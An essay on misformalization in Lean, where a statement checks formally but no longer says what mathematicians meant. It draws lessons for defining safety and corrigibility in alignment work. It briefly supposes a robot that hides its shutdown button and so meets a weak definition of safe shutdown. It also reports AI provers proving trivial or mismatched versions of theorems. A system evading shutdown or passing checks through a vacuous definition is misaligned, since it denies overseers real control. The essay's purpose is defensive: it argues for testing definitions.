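Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. A statement that isn't is a misformalization. Xena Project gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful, although nobody could prove it.

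The contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 misformalizations, which we can group by where the mistake came from:

| Source of the mistake | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a clear statement | Requiring all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, including the zeros above its highest power | 252 |
| Details the original left unsaid | Asking about every N when the author meant every large enough N | 23 |
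| The original text | A paper leaves out "at most" from a condition | 16 |

The polynomial example shows a dangerous kind of mistake. Zero is even, so no polynomial meets the definition, which makes any claim about all such polynomials vacuously true and easy to prove.

A similar mistake is easy to make in alignment. Suppose we define a safe robot as one that satisfies

if someone presses the shutdown button, the robot shuts down

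A robot that hides the button satisfies this definition because nobody ever presses it. An AI system could prove that the robot is safe, and Lean would accept the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, warn that an AI model can produce a flawless proof of a trivial or irrelevant version of a problem. They note that mathematicians needed about a century to settle which solids Euler's formula covers. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports cases in which an AI system's proofs were valid but its formal statements no longer matched the intended theorems. Some statements assumed what was supposed to be derived. The project relied on human reviewers to catch these errors.

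Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena Project counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper rather than the conjecture. This doesn't cast doubt on what Lean checked, but readers have to look at the formal statement to know what that was.

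Checking a formal statement can be a lot of work. An AI company called Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to the statement, and the Xena Project knows of nobody who has carefully checked them all. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof worked, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. We can't rely on this in alignment, because accidentally defining "safe" too weakly would make a safety theorem easier to prove.

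### Testing definitions before relying on them

Mathematicians have found ways to catch such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 test statements, simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Automated provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the open problems, and most of the proofs and disproofs they find result from misformalizations. Some errors still get through. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match their originals, although only three of these weakened the claim.

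Alignment researchers could test their definitions in the same way. A definition of safe shutdown could come with a list of robots it must accept or reject, including the one that hides the button. Whenever someone changed the definition, AI provers could check it against the whole list. The list would cover only the failures people had thought of, but it would grow as they found new ones.

When proofs take little work, it is also easier to keep several definitions. Contributors to the collection may state one conjecture in several ways when the original is ambiguous, and provers can help show whether two versions are equivalent. With definitions of corrigibility, researchers could use provers to look for a system that satisfies one definition and violates another, then decide whether that system should count as corrigible. They could find a bad definition's faults before building much on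 it, which would make it easier to abandon. They would still need experiments to check whether a real network meets a theorem's assumptions.

Carnap thought that a good explication should lead to many general statements, which in mathematics means theorems. When theorems were hard to prove, having many of them was some evidence that a definition was worth having. An AI system can now prove hundreds of theorems about a useless definition, so the number of theorems has become a poor proxy for a definition's value.
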